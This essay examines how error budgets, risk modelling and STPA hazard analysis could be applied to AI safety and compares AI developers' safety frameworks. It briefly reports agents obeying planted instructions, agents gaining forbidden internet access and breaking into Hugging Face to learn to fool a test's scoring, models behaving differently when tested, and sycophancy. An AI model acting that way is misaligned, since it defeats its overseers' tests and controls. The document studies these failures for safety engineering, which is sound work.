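*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes systems that fail while their measurements look normal. Bajaj, an independent researcher, collected 36 public incidents and classed 19 (53%) as silent, meaning that no alert went off and people found the failure through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. None of the four infrastructure failures was silent, but eight of the 13 safety and compliance failures were.

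These incidents come mainly from court documents, regulators, company postmortems and the press, so somebody eventually noticed every one of them. The 53% is therefore a poor estimate of how much a particular monitor misses, but it does support the idea that developers should look for failures that trigger no alarm.

Bajaj also proposes a failure budget that depends on what people use the model for.

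| Use | Permitted failures per 1,000 requests, after weighting |
|---|---|
| Decisions such as credit or medical triage | 1 |
| Serving customers | 5 |
| Internal work, such as summarising documents | 20 |
| Experiments | 100 |

A critical failure counts as three, a high-severity failure as two, a medium one as one and a low one as half. Legal, compliance, product and engineering staff choose the class together before anyone selects a model. This order is sensible because they can't adjust the limit to suit a model they already want to use.

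Bajaj illustrates the budget with an imaginary lender that makes 100,000 requests a month and observes one critical and one high-severity failure, which together count as five. Bajaj puts this at 50% of the budget, which triggers a warning, but the paper's formula gives 5%, which counts as healthy. Under that formula, the lender could have 33 critical failures in a month and still be within its limit.

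That limit seems generous for credit decisions or medical triage. Bajaj says it is consistent with the Basel rules on banks' model risk, but cites a European Union regulation on financial firms' digital resilience.

The formula also counts only failures that someone observed. If every failure had a weight of one, the 900 flags would yield 90 failures against a limit of 200. The budget would be 45% used and rated "healthy", even if the true total were 225. Bajaj used the incidents to check the categories of failure and did not test the budget on a real deployment.

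The choice of severity weights can affect whether releases stop as much as the monitor does. Suppose the 150 estimated failures are 120 low, 24 medium, four high and two critical. With Bajaj's weights they add up to 98, about half of a budget of 200. If a critical failure counted as 100 instead of three, the total would be 292 and releases would stop.

Bajaj's weights treat six trivial failures as equal to one critical failure, so wiping a customer's database would use as much of the budget as sending six emails to the wrong colleague. A very large weight for critical failures would avoid that, but a single one would then dominate the total, so the team might as well treat them separately. The team could agree to stop the agent after one such failure, as in Google's example of the app that showed private contacts to strangers.

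*The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) proposes a separate budget for agent actions that nobody can undo. All the agents share the budget, because a thousand of them might each make a payment that looks harmless by itself. Before an agent acts, the system charges the action to the budget, and it blocks the action if the total would exceed the limit. In the paper's results, checks on single actions approved every action, and the agents together exceeded the limit by up to 48 times. The shared budget kept them within the limit whenever the system charged the correct amount for each action.

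Blocking an action is better than counting the damage afterwards, but someone still has to decide how much of the budget each action would use. That amount is another kind of severity weight, and the paper leaves open how to set it cautiously when actions depend on one another.

### One attack, many failures

Engineers can measure how often a hardware part fails because parts wear out or break at random. Khlaaf points out that software failures come from a flaw in the design, so they recur whenever the same conditions do, until someone changes the design. She concludes that methods built for random failures don't suit AI systems.

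Her objection doesn't rule out counting, since reliability engineers have long counted software errors. But last month's count predicts next month's only if people use the system in much the same way, and attackers change their methods on purpose. Once somebody finds a way around a safeguard and posts it online, hundreds of people can copy it.

Such copying makes the monthly total much less predictable. If 150 failures happen independently, chance alone would typically move the total by about 12 from month to month. If they come from five attacks that each succeed 30 times, chance would typically move it by about 67. Two extra attacks could raise a team's total from 150 to more than 200, and two fewer could make its model look much safer.

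Burn-rate alerts help here. Suppose copies of one method cause 180 failures in a day, against a budget of 200 for 28 days. The burn rate is

180 ÷ (200 ÷ 28) = 25,

which is high enough to page an engineer under Google's rules. The alert can't go off until the monitor recognises the method, however, and a new method may be exactly what it misses.

Failures can also multiply without an attacker. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) describes an invented example in which an agent mistakes a harmless login for a stolen password and records this in memory shared with other agents, which believe it and start locking people's accounts. The paper recommends measuring how many further errors each error causes on average, and keeping that number below one. Counting the original error, an average of 0.5 leads to two errors in total, and an average of 0.9 leads to ten.

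A team should therefore count the failures to gauge how much harm people may have suffered, and also count the separate causes to see how many repairs it has to make.

Computer security has a similar problem. Thomson and Laing proposed extending error budgets to security in 2019. The next year Kiran Mahesh ND (2020), an engineer at the technology company NCR, scored 43 software deployments against five controls, three of which were security tools. Only five deployments passed one of the security checks. Such a score measures precautions, which are easier to count than successful attacks, but passing a check doesn't prove that an attack would fail.

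An AI developer could count the days that each known way around a safeguard stays unfixed. If engineers block one method after four days, another after six and a third after 20, they have used 30 days of the budget. They can measure this without knowing how many people used each method, and faster repairs lower the total. Engineers could also lower it by looking for fewer weaknesses, so managers should check how much testing they do.

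### Dividing the budget by component

When failures exceed the limit, the team has to find the cause. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) proposes separate risk budgets for an AI system's data, hardware and model. It defines risk as expected harm, which is the probability of each outcome multiplied by its severity, summed over all outcomes. If any component exceeds its budget, the system needs correction, even when total risk is within the overall limit.

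Software monitors the AI system's inputs and behaviour and compares them with its own predictions. When they differ, it estimates which component has become riskier and intervenes, for example by limiting computing power or changing the model's configuration. An organisation must check that the intended use is legal before setting any of these budgets.

The component risks are inferred, and different components can produce the same behaviour. If an agent obeys a planted instruction, the cause may be its training data or how its developer trained it. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that their method can fail to separate such causes. With the 900 flags, the developer at least has 90 confirmed failures to start from.

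They prove many results about when the method would keep risk within budget, but the proofs depend on strong assumptions. One result says how often an intervention must work to stop total risk from rising. Suppose a successful intervention lowers the risk of the one component over its budget by 0.2, and an unsuccessful one lets each of the three components' risk grow by up to 0.1. Interventions must then succeed at least

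0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.2) = 60%

of the time. Banerjee and Raju say that a developer has to establish the real success rate by experiment. Their paper offers proofs and an illustrative example, and does not list a trial on a real deployment among its contributions. For now, a postmortem is a more dependable way to find out which component failed.

### When the model changes

A new model version can suddenly change the failure rate, but a four-week count still includes the old version's failures until they are four weeks old. A team should therefore start a separate count for each version.

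The new count may take a while to become useful. A team that sees no failures in n tasks can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3/n. To show that the rate is under one in 100,000, it needs 300,000 tasks without a failure. If its monitor catches only 60% of failures, it needs 500,000 tasks without a confirmed failure.

The agents in the example carry out about 714,000 tasks a day. If the developer moved all the tasks to the new version at once, that version would complete 500,000 in 17 hours. With 1% of the tasks, it would need 70 days, by which time the developer might have another version ready. The developer could start at 1% to catch severe problems, then raise the share in steps.

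Early results may also look too good, because attackers need time to learn the new model's weaknesses. The team has to retest the monitor, since a new model may fail in ways the monitor's designers never saw.

### Restricting agents instead of stopping releases

Halting releases does nothing about the model already running, so Telukunta and colleagues propose a response that suits agents better. They set an error budget for agents' decisions. Actions based on invented information, actions outside the agent's scope, policy breaches and excessive costs count against it, along with ordinary software failures. Agents get more freedom while plenty of budget remains and more human review as it runs low. Once it runs out, nobody may expand what the agents can do.

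Under this scheme, the developer with 225 estimated failures could require a person's approval before an agent deletes data or sends money, while still letting people use the agent to sort files. However, the budget formula weights a cost overrun and a policy breach equally, so it also needs severity weights.

Human review also takes a lot of labor. If 2% of the 20 million tasks needed four minutes of review each, the work would take about 26,700 hours in four weeks, or the full-time work of 167 people. Telukunta and colleagues warn that people asked to supervise more than they can handle will just approve everything. A developer that tightens review without adding reviewers may record fewer failures while people approve the same actions without checking them.

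Telukunta and colleagues carried out three studies, none of which tests the budget. They classified 62 public incidents, examined the documentation of 22 tools, and scored 35 companies' deployments from public evidence. All 35 were in the lowest band of a scale whose highest level includes agents controlled by error budgets. They say they have run a mechanism for each of their principles in large companies, but they publish no figures on how often a budget ran low, how much freedom the agents lost, or whether failures then fell.

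### The cost of a tight limit

A model that refuses every request never gives a harmful answer. Any limit on harmful answers therefore pushes developers toward models that refuse more harmless requests, a problem known as over-refusal.

Suppose a model receives a million questions about biology, and 1,000 of them come from people who want to do harm. The team can choose between two settings for its classifier.

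| Setting | Harmful requests blocked | Harmful requests that pass | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 90% | 100 | 9,990 (1%) |
| Stricter | 99% | 10 | 49,950 (5%) |

The stricter setting prevents 90 harmful answers but refuses another 39,960 harmless requests, or 444 for each harmful answer prevented. That may be justified if the harmful answers could help someone make a poison, but may not be if they would only be rude.

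The same trade-off applies to agents. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) evaluates an agent's autonomy with a formula that takes the value of the work and subtracts the money, risk and human attention involved. The paper warns against giving agents risky work that is hard to check, but also against paying an engineer for repetitive work that an agent could do safely. The formula is conceptual, and someone would have to decide how to weigh a failure against an hour of an engineer's time.

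A developer could set a second budget for over-refusal, so that a team can't meet the first by refusing everything. Reviewers would have to judge a sample of refused requests, and they would sometimes misjudge what a person intended. Still, refusals are easier to sample than missed failures because the system records every one. If the classifier exceeds both budgets, changing its threshold will reduce one kind of error but increase the other, and the team can use the two figures to ask for time to build a better classifier.

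## Rare and catastrophic harm

An error budget permits some failures, so it doesn't suit failures that nobody will accept. Treynor Sloss now agrees. He and his colleague Tim Falzone write in *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, an article for the computing association USENIX, that error budgets worked well when Google's products were mostly web services that stored little data. Some products now have "error budgets of zero", because Google wants to prevent every privacy breach and data loss, no matter how quickly its engineers could respond.

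The worst harms that AI developers try to prevent, such as mass poisonings, belong in the same group. A company wouldn't set a monthly allowance for them, as it may for rude answers.

### Why nobody can use a budget of zero

With a target of 100%, developers have nothing to spend on a risky launch, and the first failure breaks the target.

Engineers can't track an error budget of zero, because calculating its burn rate would mean dividing by zero. A chart of failures would stay flat until the disaster, whether the service had been safe all along or had avoided disaster several times by luck.

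Teams also cannot trade catastrophic failures for faster launches. If no such failures are permitted, a developer who wants to launch has to claim that there is no risk, which no engineer can honestly confirm.

The usual penalty is also a poor fit for rare and catastrophic harm. If an app showed one user's private contacts to a stranger, a policy like Thurgood's would stop counting the failure after 28 days, even though the stranger might still have the contacts. The leak would use only 0.1 per cent of a shared budget of 1,000 errors. In its 2016 book, Google already treated such a leak as a reason to take the whole service down.

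An error budget of zero means that the company won't accept a certain loss in exchange for speed. The risk remains, and engineers still have to decide how much work to put into preventing the loss. In the Google podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, the engineer Jeffrey Snover recalls that Treynor Sloss recruited him to work on this problem. Treynor Sloss wanted to keep the balance between reliability and innovation without the losses that an error budget allows.

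### What a clean record shows

A team might hope to show from its record that a disaster is very unlikely. Suppose each trial has the same chance *p* of failure, and the trials are independent. The chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the 95% upper bound, we look for the value of *p* that would give such a clean run only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. When *n* is large, the answer is therefore close to the same bound that a team would use for a new model version:

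*p* = 3 ÷ *n*.

To show that the chance of a catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000 a year, a developer would need 3 ÷ 0.0001 = 30,000 years without one. A single catastrophe in that time would raise the requirement to about 47,000 years. Ten years without a catastrophe would look like a good record to most managers, but they are consistent with an annual chance as high as 26%.

The developer would probably fail this test even if it met the limit. If the true risk were 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of 30,000 clean years would be only 5%. For a 90% chance of a clean run, the true risk would have to be about 1 in 285,000 a year.

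Manufacturers can shorten the wait by running many copies. A thousand identical pumps build up 30,000 years of operation in 30 years. This doesn't work for a catastrophe that would affect a whole country, because there is only one country to observe. AI developers also replace their models within months, and each new model needs a new record. Even in a laboratory, running a thousand copies of a model on the same question doesn't give a thousand independent trials, because the copies share the same flaws.

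### What testing can't show

Aircraft engineers faced this problem when they began to rely on software to keep planes in the air. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a program that may fail on only one in a billion ten-hour flights. They calculated that engineers would have to wait ten billion hours, on average, to see its first failure.

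| Copies under test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Even then, one failure would give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

Airliners must have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours, which is less strict than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that, at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and that each aircraft has several systems that could cause one.

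Engineers could instead fix each bug as they find it and project the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experiment in which one program's chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. Finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years because the remaining bugs cause failures so rarely.

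Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. Twelve times as much testing increased the average time between failures by a factor of less than four. They also cite a study of some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

Systems that rarely receive input are an exception if engineers can test them quickly. Butler and Finelli calculate that engineers could check the one-in-a-billion target in 16 days if a system received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second. An AI developer could look for safeguards of this kind, such as an emergency shutdown that has to work once or twice a year and that engineers can test thousands of times an hour. The exception doesn't cover a monitor that reads millions of agents' tasks. Someone also has to decide whether each test result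 is correct, which often takes longer than running the test.

#### Confidence from other sources

People usually have some reason to trust a system besides its test results. To see how much work those other reasons have to do, Littlewood and Strigini imagine an observer with no prior opinion, who watches a program run for *t₀* hours without failing. For that observer, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours is

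*t₀* ÷ (*t₀* + *t*).

The observer can therefore give even odds that the program will run without failure for as long as it already has. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another million is about 0.1%. Anyone much more confident than that must already have been confident before the test.

A developer might point to its record of success on earlier projects. If its methods have met a strict requirement *n* times out of *n*, the same reasoning gives a chance of (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2) that they will meet it next time. After five successes, the chance that the sixth project will fall short is still one in seven. This calculation assumes that the sixth project resembles the other five, which is doubtful for AI models because developers make each new model to do things that the last one couldn't.

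Backup safeguards are another common reason for confidence. Suppose a developer has three safeguards, each of which misses 1% of attacks. If they failed independently, all three would miss only one attack in a million. But Littlewood and Strigini report that separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Suppose 1% of attacks are so unusual that each safeguard misses half of them, and 0.5% of the rest. Each one still misses about 1% overall, but all three together miss one attack in 800.

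#### Twenty years later

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back on their earlier article and concluded that its message still held. Cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but engineers then had to ask whether they could trust the simulation and the software that checked the results. Requirements had also become stricter. The emergency shutdown system at Britain's Sizewell B reactor was required to fail no more than once in ten million demands. For the equivalent system in the EPR, a newer type of reactor proposed for Britain, the limit was once in a billion.

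Littlewood and Strigini also corrected readers who credited them with a fixed limit on what anyone can prove. The limit depends on the system and the evidence, so they want engineers to state both the claimed failure rate and how confident they are in it. Some safety specialists they respect reject such figures as self-delusion when the danger is a design flaw. Littlewood and Strigini reply that specialists who disagree about which practices are safest are already arguing about probabilities.

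Their conclusion about a system that can't pass such a test is useful for AI. The people responsible can decline to use it or openly set a less strict requirement. They should treat the choice as a political decision about acceptable risk, and not overstate the technical evidence to justify it.

All these calculations are valid only if the tests resemble real use. An AI model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. In 2026, Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool a test's scoring.

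### Calculating a risk from its parts

Nuclear engineers have to estimate the chance of a meltdown without waiting for meltdowns to happen. They use the failure rates of pumps, valves and generators, which break often enough to count, and a model of which combinations of failures would damage the reactor's core. Some American plants use this estimate as a budget.

A plant's licence limits how long it may run while a safety component is out of service. The limit is traditionally a fixed time, such as three days. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets approved plants calculate a longer one, as long as the outage adds no more than 1 in 100,000 to the probability of core damage:

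permitted time = 0.00001 ÷ (yearly risk with the component out − normal yearly risk).

Suppose the model puts the normal risk of core damage at 2 in 100,000 a year, and the risk with an emergency pump out of service at 22 in 100,000. The increase is 0.0002 a year, so the operators have

0.00001 ÷ 0.0002 = 0.05 years,

or about 18 days. The Commission also sets a maximum of 30 days, whatever the calculation gives.

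Suppose a second component breaks on the ninth day and raises the increase to 0.0008 a year. The operators have already used about half the allowance. They now use it four times as fast, so the rest lasts just over two days. If they can't repair either component by then, they normally have to shut the reactor down.

Engineers can use and track this budget, unlike a budget of zero, and can get credit for using less of it. A crew that repairs the first pump in four days uses 22% of the allowance, while a crew that takes 14 days uses 77%. A manager can see the difference even though neither crew has had an accident.

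The method depends on a lot of data and supervision. The industry pools decades of records on how often each type of component fails. Specialists from outside the plant review its risk model, the Commission has to approve the method before the plant uses it, and government inspectors work at the site. Even so, Littlewood and Strigini warn that engineers usually derive such models from the system's own design, so the model may not account for a mistake in the design.

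An AI developer could use the same formula to limit how long its agents may run while a monitor is out of service. But it would need to know how much the monitor reduces the yearly risk of a disaster, and it doesn't have decades of records to estimate that from.

#### Risk models for AI

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers could begin modelling risks. Most of the team work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk. They divide the work into describing each step from the source of a danger to the harm it causes, and estimating how likely and severe each step is. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already calls on signatories to model the largest risks.

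At the end of 2025 they found that most published estimates measured only what a model can do. A high score on a hacking test shows that a model could help an attacker, but not how many attackers would use it, which targets they would choose or how much damage they would do. The public studies that did describe scenarios mostly covered one field each, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and usually stopped before the harm itself. A developer therefore couldn't simply compare a published figure with a limit.

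An invented example shows how such a model works. Suppose 200 groups a year ask a model to help them attack a power grid. The safeguards stop 90%, so 20 groups get help. Of those, 5% carry out an attack, and 1% of the attacks cause a disaster. The expected number of disasters is

200 × 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.01 a year,

or one in a century.

The developer can test the safeguards to estimate the share that gets past them. The other three figures would have to come largely from experts. If each of those could be off by a factor of three, the result could be off by a factor of 27. The true rate might then be anywhere from one disaster in 2,700 years to one in less than four years.

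The three figures are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction by chance. Analysts can therefore run a simulation that picks a value for each figure from the range the experts gave, repeats this thousands of times and shows how often each result occurs. The resulting range is narrower than the gap between the two extremes. But if the experts have read the same reports and share a mistaken assumption, the range will be too narrow. Touzet and colleagues recommend structured methods for questioning experts and checking how good their estimates are. Such checks are hardest for catastrophes, because experts can't get feedback on a forecast of something that has never happened.

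Engineers can measure an improvement more reliably than the total risk. If a better classifier stops 99% of the groups instead of 90%, two get help instead of 20. The estimated number of disasters falls by 90%, whether the starting estimate was one every 2,700 years or one every four years.

That is true only if the groups that still get through are no more dangerous than the rest. Suppose the last two are the most skilled, and 5.5% of their attacks would cause a disaster, against 0.5% for the other 18. The average for all 20 is still 1%. After the improvement, the expected number of disasters is

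2 × 0.05 × 0.055 = 0.0055 a year.

The risk has fallen by 45%, half the reduction the engineers would have claimed. Touzet and colleagues complain that published estimates often overlook such links between one step and the next.

Touzet and colleagues surveyed five fields, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that all of them combine calculated risks with fixed requirements for events they consider unacceptable. Designers of aircraft and reactors can explain what each part is for. AI developers train models instead of designing them part by part, so they can't yet make similar guarantees about what a model will never do. Touzet and colleagues want more research into models that engineers can prove are safe. Until those exist, developers could at least set fixed limits around a model, such as denying an agent access to power grid controls.

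### Looking for hazards before the loss

Engineers can also look for dangerous conditions without estimating how often they will end in disaster. Falzone and Treynor Sloss explain why Google needed a way to do this. Its engineers had learned mainly from failures, through postmortems and alerts. As they prevented more failures, they had fewer to learn from, and past outages gave them little help with one that had never happened.

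Google turned to System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding hazards that engineers can carry out with pencil and paper. It comes from the work of Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT. Klein, Holthaus and Barroso (2025) write in *STPA for Software Systems* that Google first used it in 2020, when safety engineers in aerospace, nuclear power and medicine had already used it for more than ten years. Falzone and Treynor Sloss write that Google has adopted the theory behind STPA, though a page on Google's site uses the more cautious word "exploring".

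Leveson treats an accident as a loss of control, which can occur even if no part has broken. Nolan (2020) retells one of her examples in *Constraints and Controls*. During a training exercise, a fighter pilot selected a tube holding a dummy missile and fired at another aircraft. An antenna was in front of that tube, so the plane's software fired a live missile from another tube instead. The pilot made no mistake, and the software worked as its designers intended.

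In a related argument, Khlaaf says an AI model isn't safe just because it does what its developer wants, since a system can also cause harm by carrying out its instructions. For example, a self-driving car may need to change lanes to make a turn, but its engineers need a separate rule against changing lanes when that would force another driver to brake or swerve sharply.

#### The 2021 quota outage

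Google sets a quota on the computing power and other resources that each of its internal programs may use. Another program, the "rightsizer", measures each program's usage and lowers quotas that are consistently too high. This saves money, but a program may stop working if its quota falls below its needs.

In 2021 the rightsizer received an incorrect figure for a critical service and calculated a quota far below what the service was using. Google had designed the system to hold each reduction for several weeks so that someone could step in if the new quota was wrong. But the system didn't notify anyone that a reduction was waiting, and when the delay ended, it applied the new quota and caused a significant outage.

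During those weeks Google's system was in a hazard state, a condition of a whole system that will lead to a loss if circumstances turn bad. An SLO would not have revealed this, because the service still had its old quota and could answer requests normally. Its burn rate gave no reason to alert anyone. Engineers had far more time to act than in an ordinary outage, and one message to the right engineer at any point in those weeks could have prevented this one.

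#### How the analysis works

Engineers who use STPA first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazard states that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of which people and programs control which parts of the system, and what information each of them receives. For every action on the diagram, they ask when it would be unsafe:

- when nobody takes it although the situation requires it
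- when someone takes it and it is wrong or inadequate
- when it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order
- when it stops too soon or goes on too long

Finally, they work out how each unsafe action could happen. The fault may lie in the decision, the information behind it, the delivery of the command or the part that should obey it. The table applies these four possibilities to the rightsizer and to an engineer who should reverse a faulty release. The second example comes from Klein and colleagues and from an MIT workshop, *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice* (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, 2026).

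| Where the fault lies | Rightsizer cuts a quota too far | Faulty release stays in place |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | It calculates the quota wrongly | The engineer thinks a developer is dealing with the errors |
| Information | It receives a usage figure that is too low | The monitoring is down |
| Delivery of the command | A corrected quota never reaches the quota system | A freeze on changes blocks the reversal |
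| Response to the command | The quota system handles the correct quota wrongly | The old version needs a database that no longer exists |

Thurgood's error budget policy allows urgent fixes during a freeze. If software enforced the freeze by blocking every change, it would also block the rollback that could end an outage.

Before this analysis, Google's engineers had paid much more attention to the rightsizer's calculations than to the usage figures it received. Falzone and Treynor Sloss report that this is common in the systems they examine. Google improved other parts of the system that had seemed unrelated. A different error budget for the rightsizer would not have helped. However, because they describe the outage in hindsight, their account is better evidence that STPA can explain an accident than that it would have predicted this one.

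#### A flaw found in time

Theo Klein, a reliability engineer at Google Maps, gives a better example of prediction. His colleagues had designed a program to mark closed roads on the map. It would compare each list of closures with the previous one and add any new closures. Reviewers had approved the design.

Klein asked the developers for a 90-minute session, in which they found three flaws. He describes one of them on Google's podcast. Suppose a new list includes a street that is closed for a parade, but the attempt to add the closure to the map fails. When the next list arrives, the program compares it with the last one, finds the street on both and makes no change. The map still shows the street as open, so drivers still try to use it.

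The developers asked for more sessions. Five engineers spent about 27 hours in total and found seven flaws, which they fixed by rewriting the design document. Klein once disliked STPA, but he now recommends it to everyone.

Here the engineers can show what they prevented. Anyone can follow the old design step by step and see that the street never reaches the map. This is much stronger evidence than a month without a failure, though it doesn't prove how many drivers the missing street would have affected.

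#### The same questions at an AI developer

OpenAI's tests before the Hugging Face breach can be read the same way. The company was in a hazard state for about six weeks, from the first sighting of forbidden internet access to the main break-in. The important control action was to stop the test.

Leaving the test running after the June alert was a poor decision. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the agents' message board. Agents were back on the internet a day after testing resumed, which suggests that the interruption ended too soon. Fixing only one of these problems might have left the others to cause the next breach.

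STPA can find hazards like these because its diagram includes people and procedures as well as software. It is less useful for analyzing the inside of a model. Engineers can draw an agent as a box that receives information and takes actions, but they can't list its reasons for acting the way they could list the rules in the road-closure program. They have to assume that it may take any action available to it, and concentrate on the system around it.

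### Are closed hazards a sound measure?

Falzone and Treynor Sloss report that Google has used STPA on some of its most complex systems and found hundreds of scenarios that could lead to a loss. Each analysis took engineer-weeks, which they consider relatively little. Engineers made quick fixes for some scenarios and added larger repairs to their normal plans.

A manager could easily set a target for the number of hazards closed, such as 50 per quarter. Unlike a disaster that didn't happen, a closed hazard has a description, a date and the name of the engineer who fixed it. But the count has several weaknesses.

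Engineers can describe one problem as one scenario or as ten, so the total depends partly on how they write it up. The scenarios also vary widely in their effects. Suppose one team closes 190 of the 200 scenarios it finds, but leaves open the one that could expose every customer's data. Another team closes only that one. The first team has the better figure, even though the second has done the more important work.

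Nolan describes a similar problem with repairs from postmortems. She argues that a team should be free to fix a major new risk first, even if a chart then shows managers that older, less important repairs are unfinished. If the chart counts towards promotion, engineers may leave the new risk unfixed.

Engineers can also neglect rare disasters when they choose what to fix. Klein and colleagues chart each possible repair by effort and impact. Repairs that need little effort and have a large impact are "quick wins", and those that need a lot of effort for little impact are "thankless tasks". If engineers judge impact by the harm they expect in a typical year, a difficult repair that prevents a very unlikely catastrophe could end up among the thankless tasks.

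Klein says on the podcast that Google's engineers usually do only about 20% of an STPA, because they have found so much by then. When they rank scenarios, they consider how many ways a loss could occur and, above all, how much it would cost to prevent. They don't use probability, because it is hard to estimate without many samples. Snover contrasts Google's approach with the stricter one at MIT, in which engineers designing a nuclear plant or an aircraft carrier have to solve every problem they find.

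Google's approach is sensible for road closures but harder to reconcile with an error budget of zero, because engineers who stop after a fifth of the analysis accept whatever risks the rest would have revealed. A developer whose model could help someone kill thousands of people has a stronger reason to finish the analysis.

How quickly engineers act on what they find also matters. Thomas and colleagues report that STPA has identified critical flaws several times, weeks before they led to a major outage. They present this as a success for the method, and it is good evidence that the hazards were real. But the outages still happened, so counting the hazards found would have meant crediting the team for losses it did not prevent. They also say that the work on road closures prevented a major outage for all users in a region. Engineers can easily verify that the flaw existed, but they can only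 estimate how large the outage would have been.

The count would be more reliable if engineers had to demonstrate each hazard. They would show in a test that the old system could reach the dangerous condition, and that the new one either can't or raises an alarm in time. Someone outside the team could rate the severity before anyone knew how hard the repair would be. The team would also report its oldest unresolved hazard in the most severe class, so that 190 easy repairs couldn't hide it.

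They could also measure how long the system spends in a hazard state. At Google, software could compare each pending quota with the service's current use and record how many hours passed before someone cancelled a dangerous reduction. An AI developer could measure the time from when an agent first got forbidden internet access to when engineers cut off that access. If that time fell from six weeks to an hour, managers could reward the improvement without waiting for a break-in.

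Unlike the number of disasters, these hours can be more than zero in an ordinary month, so engineers can set a limit on them and watch the trend. But engineers can count hours only for hazards that someone has thought of and can detect, so a team that stopped looking for new hazards would see its figures improve.

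## Who sets the limit and who can stop a model at an AI developer

An AI developer can count the hours its models spend in a hazard state, but the count changes little unless someone has set a limit and can stop a model that exceeds it. The closest thing AI developers have to an error budget policy is a safety framework, a public document listing the dangerous abilities a company tests its models for, the precautions it will take if it finds them, and the people who decide whether to go ahead.

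Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), but the posts on its *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November don't include a new version.

Thurgood's policy can stop the phone game's releases because the company set the limit beforehand, a monitoring system counts the errors, releases halt without further debate when the limit is reached, and the chief technology officer can settle disputes. The table compares the frameworks on these four points. It doesn't cover whether a halt under each framework would make harm less likely, the way a release freeze usually does for a website.

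| | Phone game | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | 0.1% of requests may fail in four weeks | Thresholds for a model's abilities, then a recommended "strong argument" that the risk is contained | Thresholds for abilities, then safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Thresholds for abilities, then an "acceptable" remaining risk |
| Who measures | Monitoring system | Company staff, with outside reviewers in some cases | Company staff, with outside testers if the company sees a need | Company staff, with outside experts as needed |
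| Consequence | All releases stop except urgent fixes | A promise to delay in two situations, both of which depend on competitors | No release at the High level without safeguards; development halts at Critical until OpenAI has specified safeguards | No outside release until the company accepts the remaining risk |
| Who decides | Chief technology officer, if there is a dispute | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal group | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |

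### Thresholds instead of failure rates

An SLO limits how often a service fails. The frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do, and call for precautions once a model crosses one. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if, for example, it can carry out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets by itself. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

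A few of the thresholds contain numbers, including Anthropic's for models that automate AI research. A model crosses that threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if automation has plausibly doubled the speed of AI progress. In Anthropic's illustration, computing power and efficiency each normally improve threefold over a period, or ninefold together. At double the speed, two periods' worth of progress would fit into one, an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

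In July, Anthropic clarified that it means the overall speed of progress. Suppose progress without AI tools slowed from ninefold to threefold, and the tools brought it back up to ninefold. AI would have doubled the speed, since two threefold gains make a ninefold gain, but the model would not have crossed the threshold because the overall pace would be unchanged. Anthropic concedes that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

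These numbers describe abilities, and none sets a permitted chance of harm. OpenAI classes harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but it doesn't say how small the chance of such harm must be before safeguards "sufficiently minimize" it. Google DeepMind admits that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". Two experts could read the same test results and disagree about whether to launch, with no agreed figure to settle it. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, criticizes OpenAI for not saying how sure it must be that its safeguards work, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

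The companies have a reasonable defence for setting no limit on harms that are too rare to count. Anthropic also argues that fixed tests can miss new dangers or be too strict, which is why in 2024 it stopped specifying its tests in advance. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o supports this argument, since it passed its standard evaluations and only human testers noticed a problem. But neither point explains why the frameworks' main rules set no limit on failures that are common enough to count, such as agents' unauthorised actions.

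Companies also revise their thresholds often. Anthropic's policy has had nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026, and Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* page lists four since May 2024. Frequent review is good practice for an SLO too. Anthropic's board must approve each change, and the company publishes a record of the changes, so outsiders can at least see when it loosens a limit.

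### Who measures and who decides

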